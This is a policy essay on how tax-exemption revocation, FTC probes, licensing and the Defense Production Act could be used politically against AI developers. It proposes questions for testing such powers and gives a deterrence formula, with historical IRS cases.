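# Risks of relying on politicizable enforcement tools to govern AI developers

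## What the enforcement tools are and how politics can enter them

An enforcement tool is a legal power that lets a government impose a burden on an AI developer. In the United States, the IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, antitrust and consumer-protection authorities can investigate and sue, and officials can refuse a licence where the law requires one. People who want developers to keep their public promises have proposed using these powers or creating new ones. Officials have some choice about whether, when and against whom to use each power, and they can use that choice to punish an opponent, spare a friend or frighten a company into silence.

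Developers' commitments concern safety, governance and mission, and many date from 2023 and 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find faults, and they intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

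Companies have kept these commitments unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored firms on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Because the scores rely on disclosure, they can't distinguish a broken promise from one kept privately. The retreat from pledges to pause is clearer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to stop development unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) criticizes the index's grades on the grounds that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and several of its reviewers share that view. This objection matters less for the finding about pledges, since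 the companies publish their policies and anyone can compare the versions.

Some laws now back the policies, including California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. But a company that rewrites a voluntary pledge usually breaks no statute, and no outside body has a duty to object. So reformers turn to existing powers. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asks California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets; California and Delaware have since obtained commitments from the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that Sam Altman both sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board and runs its business, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations*. Other reformers want new powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that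 Congress has not passed, would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### The tools

**Tax-exempt status.** Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts US charities from federal income tax. To qualify, a charity must be "organized and operated exclusively" for a purpose listed in the statute, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The IRS can revoke the exemption of a charity that breaks these conditions. When it did so to a charity whose officers had diverted its money, the organisation had to file a corporate tax return and donors could no longer deduct their gifts (IRS, *Determination Letter 202448014*, 2024). This tool can only be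 used against AI developers that have a charity in their structure. The obvious candidate is OpenAI, which a 501(c)(3) charity ultimately controls, as critics of the arrangement stressed in Fortune (2026). That charity, the OpenAI Foundation, holds assets of roughly $130 billion and is the largest nonprofit in the country, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Revocation would affect the foundation directly and the company only through it.

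**Antitrust and consumer-protection law.** Antitrust law forbids unlawful monopolies and agreements that restrain trade, and it lets authorities challenge mergers. A court can order an offender to change its conduct or, in extreme cases, to sell part of its business. Consumer-protection law covers how a company treats its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both and can examine practices that may be unfair or deceptive, from how a firm charges for a service to whether it misled users (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). This power can cover safety commitments, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. An FTC case can burden a company well before any judgment, since it can open with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony issued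 before any lawsuit. The demands that Anthropic and OpenAI received in October 2026 ran to 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

A licensing law requires a developer to get permission before it acts. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, contrasted this with penalties after the fact, and proposed considering licences for the wide deployment of the most capable models and possibly for their development too. They cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the approach "approval regulation" and would have developers present a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe enough, before development begins.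 Refusing a licence keeps a product off the market, whereas a fine makes it more expensive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for controls built into AI chips, points out that if licences expire, an authority can in effect revoke one by declining to renew it.

The United States has no general licensing statute for AI models, but other government powers can have a similar effect. After the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, critics from several political camps called the move licensing in disguise. The Pentagon also tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national-security grounds.

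### Discretion and its misuse

Discretion is the room an official has to decide whether, when and against whom to act. According to the chip proposal, a ruleset that is the same for everyone gives whoever sets it little arbitrary power over any particular actor, while discretionary enforcement can single out one actor for conduct that the rules could not detect. The proposal treats both as useful, which seems right. No legislature can list in advance every way a developer might mislead its users or release something dangerous, so a tool with no discretion would miss much of the conduct it was meant to prevent.

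Political misuse means using or withholding an enforcement tool for reasons of party, loyalty or speech rather than on the grounds set by law. An official who opens a tax inquiry because a developer's chief executive backed an opposing candidate is misusing the tool, even if the inquiry later turns up a real fault.

Political misuse can take the form of favouritism, in which officials spare a friendly firm or treat it leniently. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model but lets a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Favouritism is harder to detect than punishment because a firm under investigation can complain, publish the demand and go to court, while a firm that officials have left alone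 has no reason to mention it.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear an official penalty. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays Politico's reporting that in June 2026 companies were afraid even to press the White House for clarity about its rules, in case hard lobbying brought export controls or other retaliation. One adviser to the leading developers described them as "walking on eggshells". This is second-hand testimony from an unnamed source and doesn't show how much lobbying anyone gave up, but it illustrates that a company can fear retaliation without being threatened directly.

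### Where politics can enter

Politics can enter before a case exists. No agency can investigate everything, and which matters officials consider depends partly on who complains, and complainants have their own interests. In April 2026, weeks before it was due to face Elon Musk at trial, OpenAI urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. A rival's complaint may be sound, but when complaints arrive from every side, an official with a political motive can choose which one to pursue without having to invent a case.

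The choice of target is a separate matter, because several companies may have done the same thing. After the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny. The testimony demand is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI had received a demand for documents and the agency said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had also been told to testify. Showing selective targeting would require knowing which firms had comparable incidents and heard nothing from the agency.

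Someone also has to interpret the law, and a later official can read words such as "unfair", "exclusively" and "safe" differently. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, imagines that developers seeking approval must at first prove that a model won't help users build a cyber weapon and, some administrations later, must explain why it disagrees with federal policy. This is a forecast, and nobody has documented the full progression. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated a milder version, in which a regulator gradually lengthens its list of dangerous capabilities, and they suggested that legislatures could name the factors a regulator should weigh. A standard can also be missing altogether. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objected after the June 2026 restrictions that no one knew what had made the models too dangerous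 to release or what would make them safe enough.

Enforcing the companies' own commitments would not avoid this difficulty. The Future of Life Institute found that even the more complete safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. An official enforcing a framework without such thresholds would have to set them, using discretion that no legislature granted.

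Politics can also enter through the choice of penalty. The penalties that Anderljung and colleagues describe range from public naming through fines to exclusion from the market, so two firms with the same fault can be punished very differently. Even the tax code, where revocation looks all-or-nothing, allows some discretion. In the case of the diverted charity money, the IRS agent could treat the sums as excess benefits, with a possible 25% penalty and repayment with interest, or as corrections to the officers' personal tax returns. The two sides agreed on the corrections. Nothing suggests a political motive there, but an official who had one would have the same discretion.

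Finally, officials decide how a case ends. They may agree to a consent decree, a public settlement that a judge approves and the court can enforce. If they settle privately instead, outsiders have to guess whether the company fixed a fault or gave the government something unrelated. Londoño makes a similar complaint about the June restrictions, which Anthropic had to negotiate away in private talks with the White House. Officials may also drop the case, which is the easiest way to do a friend a favour because it usually produces no order for anyone to appeal.

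### Political direction and political misuse

Politics has a proper role in enforcement, since elected governments set priorities. One government may tell its agencies to spend more on deceptive AI products and less on mergers, and the next may reverse that. Such an instruction is legitimate when it serves a purpose within the statute and applies to every firm in the same position. Governments misuse enforcement when they act, or hold back, because of a particular firm's party ties, loyalty or speech.

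There is a serious case for keeping enforcement under political control. Anderljung and colleagues write that the aim of regulation is largely "to transfer power from private actors to governments who are accountable to the public". Developers currently write their own danger thresholds and can withdraw them, and voters cannot dismiss a chief executive. An agency free of political direction still has priorities, but unelected officials choose them. Those officials often rely on expertise borrowed from the companies they oversee, which creates a risk that the industry will steer its regulator.

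Accountability also allows correction. Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from 2023 to 2025, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* (2026) that temporary enforcement priorities can be relatively easy to reverse, unlike AI systems that the government has built into its own work. This is a strong point, but a new administration can't undo a company's missed launch or recover what people decided not to say. Werfel also observes that each party tends to object to broad executive power when the other holds it, then stop objecting when it takes power itself. House Republicans raised alarms about the IRS's use of AI under President Biden, and Democrats now ask similar questions under President Trump. Objections that depend on which party is in office are a poor guide to whether a power is safe.

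Legitimate enforcement and misuse are often hard to tell apart, because an official can have both a good legal ground and a bad motive. The Center for American Progress criticizes the June export controls but concedes that the action against one of the models, Mythos, may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same. The Next Web reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who was about to join OpenAI, called the government's concerns "100 percent legitimate" and its response a likely overreaction. An overreaction is an error of judgment, and it becomes misuse only if the same officials would have gone easier on a company with different politics. Even when a safety concern is real, acting on it is misuse if the officials would have overlooked the same concern at a company they favored.

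Anderljung and colleagues, early proponents of strong regulation, listed the abuse of government powers among the possible unintended consequences of their own 2023 proposal. They saw "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests" as well as by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They asked where regulatory authority should sit, what checks it needed, and how little power a regulator could have and still be effective, but they did not answer these questions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a central body to collect safety reports from developers, says that such proposals rarely confront the threat posed by the regulator itself, and warns that the body could "retaliate against labs that fall out of political favour". It adds a difficulty that the 2023 paper did not spell out: companies might join a reporting system voluntarily under a friendly government,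 and a hostile one could then inherit it without needing to change its structure.

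## How to test an enforcement tool before relying on it

People who write or support an enforcement power can't choose who will hold it in ten years, but they can work out beforehand from its terms what a hostile or partial official could do with it. The questions below are in order, from the opening of a case to another government inheriting the power.

1. Who can start a case, and who can order that person to start or drop one?
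2. How precisely does the law state the ground for a penalty?
3. How large is the penalty, and does it take effect before a court reviews it?
4. Can the target afford to wait for the court?
5. Is leniency as visible as severity?
6. What could an unfriendly successor do with the same words?

### Opening a case

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article sceptical of new technology statutes, treats an agency's choice of cases as a structural weakness and quotes Justice Jackson's warning that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get". The official who signs the order may matter less than whoever can dismiss that official. A commission that must vote before it sues is little safer than a single appointee if a president can remove any member who votes the wrong way. An agency independent of the president can still be subject to political pressure. Dickinson cites a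 1983 study by Weingast and Moran, which found that the FTC's policies shifted with changes in the congressional committees overseeing it. It also matters who hears the case, since agencies hire, pay and promote many of the adjudicators who review their actions.

The legal ground is precise enough if a developer and a judge, reading the law before anything has gone wrong, would mostly agree on what conduct breaks it. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute for directing private industry toward national defence, does badly on this test because its ground is largely the president's own opinion. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate for defence.

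Vague law can distort behaviour even when officials are honest. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a firm that must decide how careful to be before it knows what standard a court will apply. The firm may take too little care because it might escape liability anyway, or too much because each extra precaution lowers its chance of being liable. A developer unsure what "safe enough" means could therefore skimp on testing or hold back a harmless model, and an outsider would struggle to predict which.

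Precise rules can fail in a different way. Dickinson warns that when there are enough rules, an enforcer can pick the person first and then search the law books for an offence. One test is to ask how many developers are in breach on an ordinary day. If a reporting rule is so detailed that every company misses some deadline, an official can still choose any of them as a target, even though the rule's text may be perfectly clear.

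### The penalty and the wait for a court

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the structure of a penalty also affects how firms behave. If a firm that barely crosses the line must pay for all the harm that follows, including harm it would have caused even by behaving properly, it has a reason to stay well clear of the line. The extra precautions may cost more than they benefit anyone. If the firm pays only for the additional harm, that reason disappears, and the remaining danger in the model is that firms take too little care. Revoking a tax exemption or refusing a licence resembles the harsher rule, because most of the penalty applies as soon as a firm crosses the line. If the line is also vague, an official can use the threat of the penalty to frighten firms that have done nothing wrong.

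An exclusion order that takes effect on signature harms its target before a court can review it, whereas a fine that needs a court order costs the target little beyond legal fees until judgment. On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Pentagon officials gave Anthropic until Friday to accept their terms for military use of its AI. They threatened both a supply-chain risk designation and compulsion under the Defense Production Act, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Six months after that meeting, a judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported.

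Courts can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days. Rozenshtein thought that a company resisting a formal order under the Act would most likely comply under protest, since disobedience carries criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for temporary relief. How long a company can hold out depends on its cash, its contracts and how quickly its customers lose confidence. A rich company may litigate against a power that would force a start-up to settle within a week, so evaluators should consider how a tool would affect the weakest firm it covers. A threat can also succeed without an order. Rozenshtein thought that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change behavior.

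### Leniency and successors

Agencies can easily hide favouritism, partly because, as Dickinson notes, they often rely on internal guidelines and informal norms, so the public can't easily see whether they treat similar cases the same way. The practical test is whether a decision not to act leaves a record. For example, an agency might have to publish how many complaints it received and closed, explain why it dropped an investigation, or disclose what a company promised in return for a settlement.

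The Defense Production Act also shows what can happen when a power changes hands. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering title to make AI companies report on training, the results of attacks staged to find faults, and the handling of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Republicans called this overreach. Hegseth's threat in 2026 appeared to rest on a different title, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Biden's officials hadn't written those powers or used them on AI developers, but Rozenshtein argues that their precedent made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act doesn't reach AI at all. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Democratic senators objected to the new use, and that Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to give the administration tools "to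 extort American companies".

A useful exercise is to ask two lawyers, one who distrusts the present government and one who distrusts its likely successor, to each draft the most damaging order the bill's text would support. They should disregard officials' assurances about how they intend to use the power, because those assurances don't bind a successor. They should also consider the whole bill, since a bill with mild clauses may also contain a severe one.

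A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't rule a tool out. A vague ground is tolerable if nothing happens to the developer until a court agrees, and an immediate penalty is tolerable if the law limits it to a few well-defined emergencies. A tool is dangerous when it combines a vague ground with an immediate penalty and the person who controls it answers to one politician.

### Why misuse also weakens enforcement

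Supporters of a strong tool may accept some risk of misuse as the price of holding developers to their promises. But misuse also makes the tool worse at doing that. Let p1 be the chance of a penalty if a developer breaks its commitment, p0 the chance of a penalty if it keeps it, and S the size of the penalty. Breaking the commitment costs p1 × S on average and keeping it costs p0 × S. The incentive to comply is the difference:

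**(p1 − p0) × S**

A developer that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will keep its commitment if this amount exceeds what it would gain by breaking the commitment, such as the savings from skipping a promised safety test.

The idea comes from the economics of legal error. *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (Png 1986) added both kinds of mistake to the standard theory of deterrence. Sparing the guilty lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law, and punishing the innocent reduces the benefit of obeying it. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca 2012) shows that the two mistakes harm deterrence equally if people are indifferent to risk, so in the formula, lowering p1 by ten percentage points has the same effect as raising p0 by ten.

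The example below uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, with S set at 100. It compares neutral enforcement with how a developer that criticizes the government and one allied with it are treated.

| Developer's position | p1 | p0 | Average penalty if it breaks its commitment | Average penalty if it keeps it | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral enforcement | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
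| Critic of the government | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Ally of the government | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If skipping the safety test saves 30, a developer under neutral enforcement runs the test, but the critic and the ally both skip it. The critic is treated the most harshly of the three, yet it has less than half the incentive to comply that it would have under neutral enforcement, because complying gives it little protection.

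A critic may protect itself better by going quiet than by complying. If a critic that keeps its commitment can return its p0 to 0.05 by going quiet, its average penalty falls from 40 to 5. That reduction of 35 is larger than the 20 it gains by complying. If going quiet also returns p1 to 0.5, the incentive to comply rises back to 45. The agency might then see developers complying and conclude that its tool works, even though part of the tool's effect was to end public criticism.

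A larger penalty doesn't solve this. The government would have to raise S to 225 to give the outspoken critic the neutral incentive of 45, and silence would then be worth almost 79. For the ally, S would have to exceed 560. A government that finds its penalties too weak should therefore check how it applies them before increasing them.

*The Wrong Kind of Information* credits Louis Kaplow with showing, in a variety of settings, that enforcement has to balance deterrence against the chilling effect. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011) is part of that work. In the usual models, people avoid the risk of a mistaken penalty by giving up a useful activity. A developer facing political misuse may have an easier option: staying in business but no longer criticizing the government. How often people do this has to be judged from measurements of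 chilling.

### How far to trust the formula

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each could take €10 from another student at the risk of a €10 fine. In the first of two studies, 29.2% stole when every thief was fined and nobody else was. The share rose to 81.3% when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5% when every thief was fined but so were half of those who had stolen nothing. A real penalty would probably produce smaller increases, because here the fine equalled the gain, so any error made stealing pay better on average than not stealing.

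Fining honest people did more damage than letting thieves go unpunished, and the gap was clearer in the second study, at 91.7% against 75.0%. Risk aversion explains the gap, because losing your only €10 hurts more than gaining another €10 pleases. When the experimenters changed the starting sums to cancel this effect, the difference disappeared. A start-up that one adverse ruling could close may resemble those students more than a diversified company does, though a theft game for small sums is very different from corporate decision-making.

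Nobody observes p1 and p0 directly. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) complained that the field had yielded no useful predictions and lacked evidence on how often courts err and how those errors change behavior. Developers act on their beliefs about these probabilities, which can be wrong. Rizzolli and Stanca report Isaac Ehrlich's objection that a wrongful penalty can even strengthen deterrence if onlookers think the target was guilty.

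Lando (2006) argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that someone who commits a crime can still be convicted of another person's, so the risk of mistaken identity applies to the guilty and the innocent alike. By the same reasoning, if political hostility adds equally to p1 and p0, the incentive to comply doesn't change. This is a good objection to any claim that misuse must weaken compliance, but it has less force where a penalty can fall only once. Suppose a hostile government has a 37% chance of revoking a critic's licence whatever the critic does, on top of the neutral risk. The critic's p0 is then about 0.4 and its p1 about 0.68, which leaves an incentive of 28 instead of 45. The drop is smaller than in the example, where the incentive falls to 20 because hostility is assumed to affect mostly developers that behave well. Silence is still worth about 35 to the critic.

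S can also vary. An official may punish a real breach with the full 100 but harass a compliant critic with an investigation equivalent to a penalty of only 10. With the critic's chances from the table, the incentive to comply is then 60 minus 4, or 56, which is higher than under neutral enforcement. Mild harassment can therefore suppress speech without weakening compliance. Part of S is reputational, and *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, because a smaller share of the people who have one are guilty. Similarly, if customers start to see penalties against AI developers as political, a penalty for a real safety failure will carry less shame.

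Firms also value reputation for its own sake and for the staff and customers it brings. A developer may therefore keep a promise when the formula predicts that it won't, or keep criticizing the government even when doing so loses it money. Compliance is also rarely a yes-or-no choice. Schwartz points out that the theory behind the formula can't account for overcompliance, which appears once firms can choose how much care to take. A worried developer might run more safety tests if enforcement is neutral, but if enforcement is political, extra tests may not lower its risk, and it has reason to spend the money on pleasing officials instead.

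### What to look for in a real case

One sign of a high p0 is that officials penalize a developer but cannot name the breach. Other signs are a penalty soon after public criticism, no penalty for competitors that did the same thing, and an offer to drop the case in exchange for something unrelated to its legal basis. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a public dispute can also draw attention to a real fault. Contradictory reasons are stronger evidence. Rozenshtein, for example, found it hard to reconcile the Pentagon's description of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk with its threat to compel access to the company's technology because it was essential to defence.

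The judge in that dispute found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. One ruling can't establish how often such penalties occur, but this case suggests a problem worse than a high p0. Anthropic was refusing to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, limits it had maintained since it entered the defence market. If dropping those limits would have spared it the penalty, Anthropic was more likely to face a penalty for keeping its commitment than for breaking it. In that case, the incentive in the formula was negative, and a larger penalty would have increased the pressure to drop the limits.

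Signs of a low p1 are harder to find because they are mostly things that didn't happen. An agency might leave a well-documented complaint unanswered, political appointees might overrule staff who recommended a case, or a settlement might require no change in conduct. Each can have an innocent explanation. The agency may lack money or evidence, and if the developer only rewrote a voluntary pledge, there may be no law to enforce. Comparing the developer with other firms that did the same thing helps tell these explanations from favouritism. If nobody is penalized, the tool is probably weak or underfunded. If critics are penalized more than friends for similar conduct, that points to favouritism.

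## Tax-exempt status

### How a charity gains and loses its exemption

Most organisations that want section 501(c)(3) status apply to the IRS, which sends a determination letter if it agrees that they qualify. They must then file a public annual return, the Form 990, stay out of election campaigns and keep their lobbying within limits. The IRS recognized 1.5 million tax-exempt organisations of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* (2026), and it audits few of them. Organisations most often lose their exemption by failing to file a return for three consecutive years, which triggers automatic revocation.

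Deliberate revocation takes much longer. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes the stages. The IRS may begin with a compliance check, in which it reviews a charity's forms and asks questions but doesn't inspect its books. The charity can refuse, though the IRS may open an audit if it has concerns. In an audit, examiners can inspect the books, question staff and summon records from third parties such as a bank. If they conclude that the charity no longer qualifies for exemption, the IRS sends a proposed revocation with its facts and reasons, and the charity generally has 30 days to protest to the agency's appeals office.

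A charity keeps its exemption until the IRS issues a final letter revoking it. Section 7428 then gives the charity 90 days to ask the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to declare the decision wrong, provided it has already used the IRS's internal appeal. Few charities have challenged a revocation this way. An applicant for exemption can also sue if the IRS has not ruled after 270 days.

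A charity that loses its exemption can continue as a taxable organisation, but it owes the 21% federal corporate tax on its taxable income and its donors can no longer deduct their gifts. Section 7428 protects an individual's deductions while the charity's lawsuit is pending, but only up to $1,000, which is little help to a charity that relies on large donations. A private foundation, meaning a charity with one or a few main funders, may also owe a termination tax equal to its net assets or the total tax benefit it has received from its status, whichever is less.

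Ordinary revocation offers fairly good prior process and judicial review, but the protections under section 501(p) of the tax code are weaker. If the executive branch designates an organisation as a terrorist group or a supporter of one under certain laws and orders, the organisation loses its exemption immediately, and the IRS need not investigate. Protect Democracy's *Nonprofit primer* (2026) points out that the organisation can't challenge the suspension through tax proceedings and has to challenge the designation in court.

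Congress has come close to widening this route. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 382 to 11 for a bill letting the Treasury Secretary suspend the tax exemptions of groups the Secretary found to be supporting terrorist organisations. In November, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, a bill with the same provision passed the House by only 219 to 184, because most Democrats had turned against it. The provision had barely changed, but Trump's administration was now likely to be the one using it. The bill never became law.

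### The public-policy ground

Until 1970, the IRS exempted private schools from tax regardless of their policies on race. It then stopped exempting schools that discriminated by race, and in 1976 it revoked the exemption of Bob Jones University, a Christian institution in South Carolina, retroactively to December 1970. The university had admitted no Black students until 1971 and still banned interracial dating. Section 501(c)(3) doesn't mention racial discrimination, but the Supreme Court upheld the revocation 8–1 in *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983). The majority reasoned that the exemption depends on common-law standards of charity, so an exempt organization must serve the public and must not act contrary to a fundamental public policy.

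The doctrine is useful because it lets the IRS stop subsidizing harmful conduct that Congress never listed. The Court tried to keep it narrow. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the IRS should use it only where there was "no doubt" about the policy, and all three branches of government had acted against segregation for decades. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, agreed that Congress could deny exemptions to racially discriminatory schools but thought it had not. Justice Powell agreed with the result but worried about making an exemption depend on agreement with the government.

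The same case also involved leniency. In January 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would stop defending the IRS's position and restore the university's exemption. The Supreme Court had to appoint an outside lawyer, William Coleman, to argue the IRS's side. If the administration had done this before the case reached the Court, there might have been nobody to object.

According to ICNL, the IRS has invoked the public policy doctrine almost exclusively against racial discrimination in education. In September 2026 the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule, also limited to education, under which a private school would lose its exemption for any policy that discriminates by race (WilmerHale, *IRS Proposed Regulation on Tax-Exempt Schools and Other Nonprofits' Diversity Initiatives*, 2026). The rule reverses the direction of the doctrine, because the IRS says it may cover programmes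 meant to increase diversity, even lawful ones. Law360 reports that as many as 18,000 schools could be at risk (*IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies*).

Two governments have derived nearly opposite instructions from the same phrase, and that is the important fact for judging this ground on its text. The proposed rule does have a respectable argument behind it. Its drafters cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, and a ban on racial preference in either direction is at least consistent. The government is also making the change openly, with 60 days for comment and a start date of May 31, 2027. But the proposal doesn't define which programmes are discriminatory, and WilmerHale, a law firm that advises universities, warns that other kinds of charity may be affected as the guidelines develop.

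### Who can ask for an audit

Richard Nixon's White House tried to use the IRS against its opponents. In September 1972 the president's counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of staff and donors from George McGovern's rival campaign. Walters took it to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and the staff of Congress's joint tax committee later found no evidence that the agency had acted on it. But between 1969 and 1973 an IRS unit called the Special Service Staff gathered files on more than 11,000 people and organisations, many of which it had picked for their political activity. Honest officials could refuse a list from the White House, but the unit's employees were doing their assigned work.

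In 1998, Congress outlawed requests like Dean's. Section 7217 of the tax code bars the president, the vice president, their staffs and most of the cabinet from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to "conduct or terminate" an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer's liability (OpenJurist, *26 USC 7217*). A violation carries up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, and failing to do so is also a crime.

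The word "terminate" also makes some favouritism illegal. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) relied on it in May 2026 to argue that the president could not lawfully obtain a settlement that stopped the IRS from examining his own returns.

The section has gaps, however. It omits the attorney general, as Protect Democracy notes, and it also omits members of Congress. In January 2026 Jason Smith (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to the IRS questioning whether the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) still qualified for exemption. A cabinet secretary who wrote to request an audit of that branch could have committed a crime, but a committee chairman can name a target without facing the section's penalties. Congress does have legitimate reasons to ask such questions, and pressure from both parties preceded the IRS's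 audits of more than three dozen exempt hospitals in 2024.

The phrase "particular taxpayer" leaves another gap. A president who orders the IRS to pursue a category of organisations hasn't clearly named a particular taxpayer, even if everybody knows who belongs to the category. The Treasury Secretary may also make a written request that follows from a change in tax policy. The section is also written as if the people making requests and the people receiving them are different. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also acting IRS commissioner, so an official whom the law bars from requesting an audit was running the agency that conducts audits.

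Enforcement is also difficult. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* gives a former president at least presumptive immunity for official acts. The duty to report depends on employees who may fear for their jobs. A top official at the Treasury and the IRS reportedly lost their position after raising concerns about political influence over audits (Cohn, 2026, *Senate Democrats probe political interference in IRS tax audits*). If that report is accurate, it may discourage other employees from reporting.

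### The Tea Party applications

Section 7217 does not address bias that begins inside the agency, which many Republicans believe happened after 2010. In 2010, IRS staff in Cincinnati began setting aside applications from groups that might be too involved in politics. The inspector general's *Inappropriate Criteria Were Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2013) found that staff searched for names such as "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12", and later for files that criticized how the country was being run. Many of the groups wanted 501(c)(4) status, a separate exemption for social welfare organisations that allows more political activity but gives donors no deduction.

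The auditors reviewed 296 of the cases that staff had set aside. By December 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and denied none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been open for between 206 and 1,138 days. The auditors saw no sign of significant campaign activity in about a third of the files, so staff had some reason to look closely at the rest. The IRS was at fault for selecting applications by name and viewpoint and then leaving them unresolved for so long.

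A group could have appealed a formal refusal, but a delay gave it very little to appeal. Section 7428 didn't cover 501(c)(4) applicants until Congress added them in 2015. The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff wrote that donors stopped giving, interest fell and some groups closed, according to Tax Notes' *House Oversight Staff Report Details IRS Investigation Findings*. The staff were building a case against the agency, and a small political group can fail for many reasons, but two years without an answer could plausibly force a new organisation to close.

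Accounts of the IRS's motive differ. A committee report of the U.S. House of Representatives alleged that Lois Lerner, who ran the exempt organisations division, had improperly influenced action "against only conservative organizations". The inspector general's second review, in 2017, makes "only" hard to defend, because it examined 17 other selection criteria that the IRS had used between 2004 and 2013, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN successors" (ACORN was a left-leaning network of community groups). Tax Notes' *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions* recorded that the Senate Finance Committee's Republican chairman, Orrin Hatch, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, disagreed about the conclusions of the committee's joint inquiry. The Justice Department found mismanagement but no evidence of a political motive, and closed its criminal investigation in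 2015 without charges. It declined to reopen the case under President Trump.

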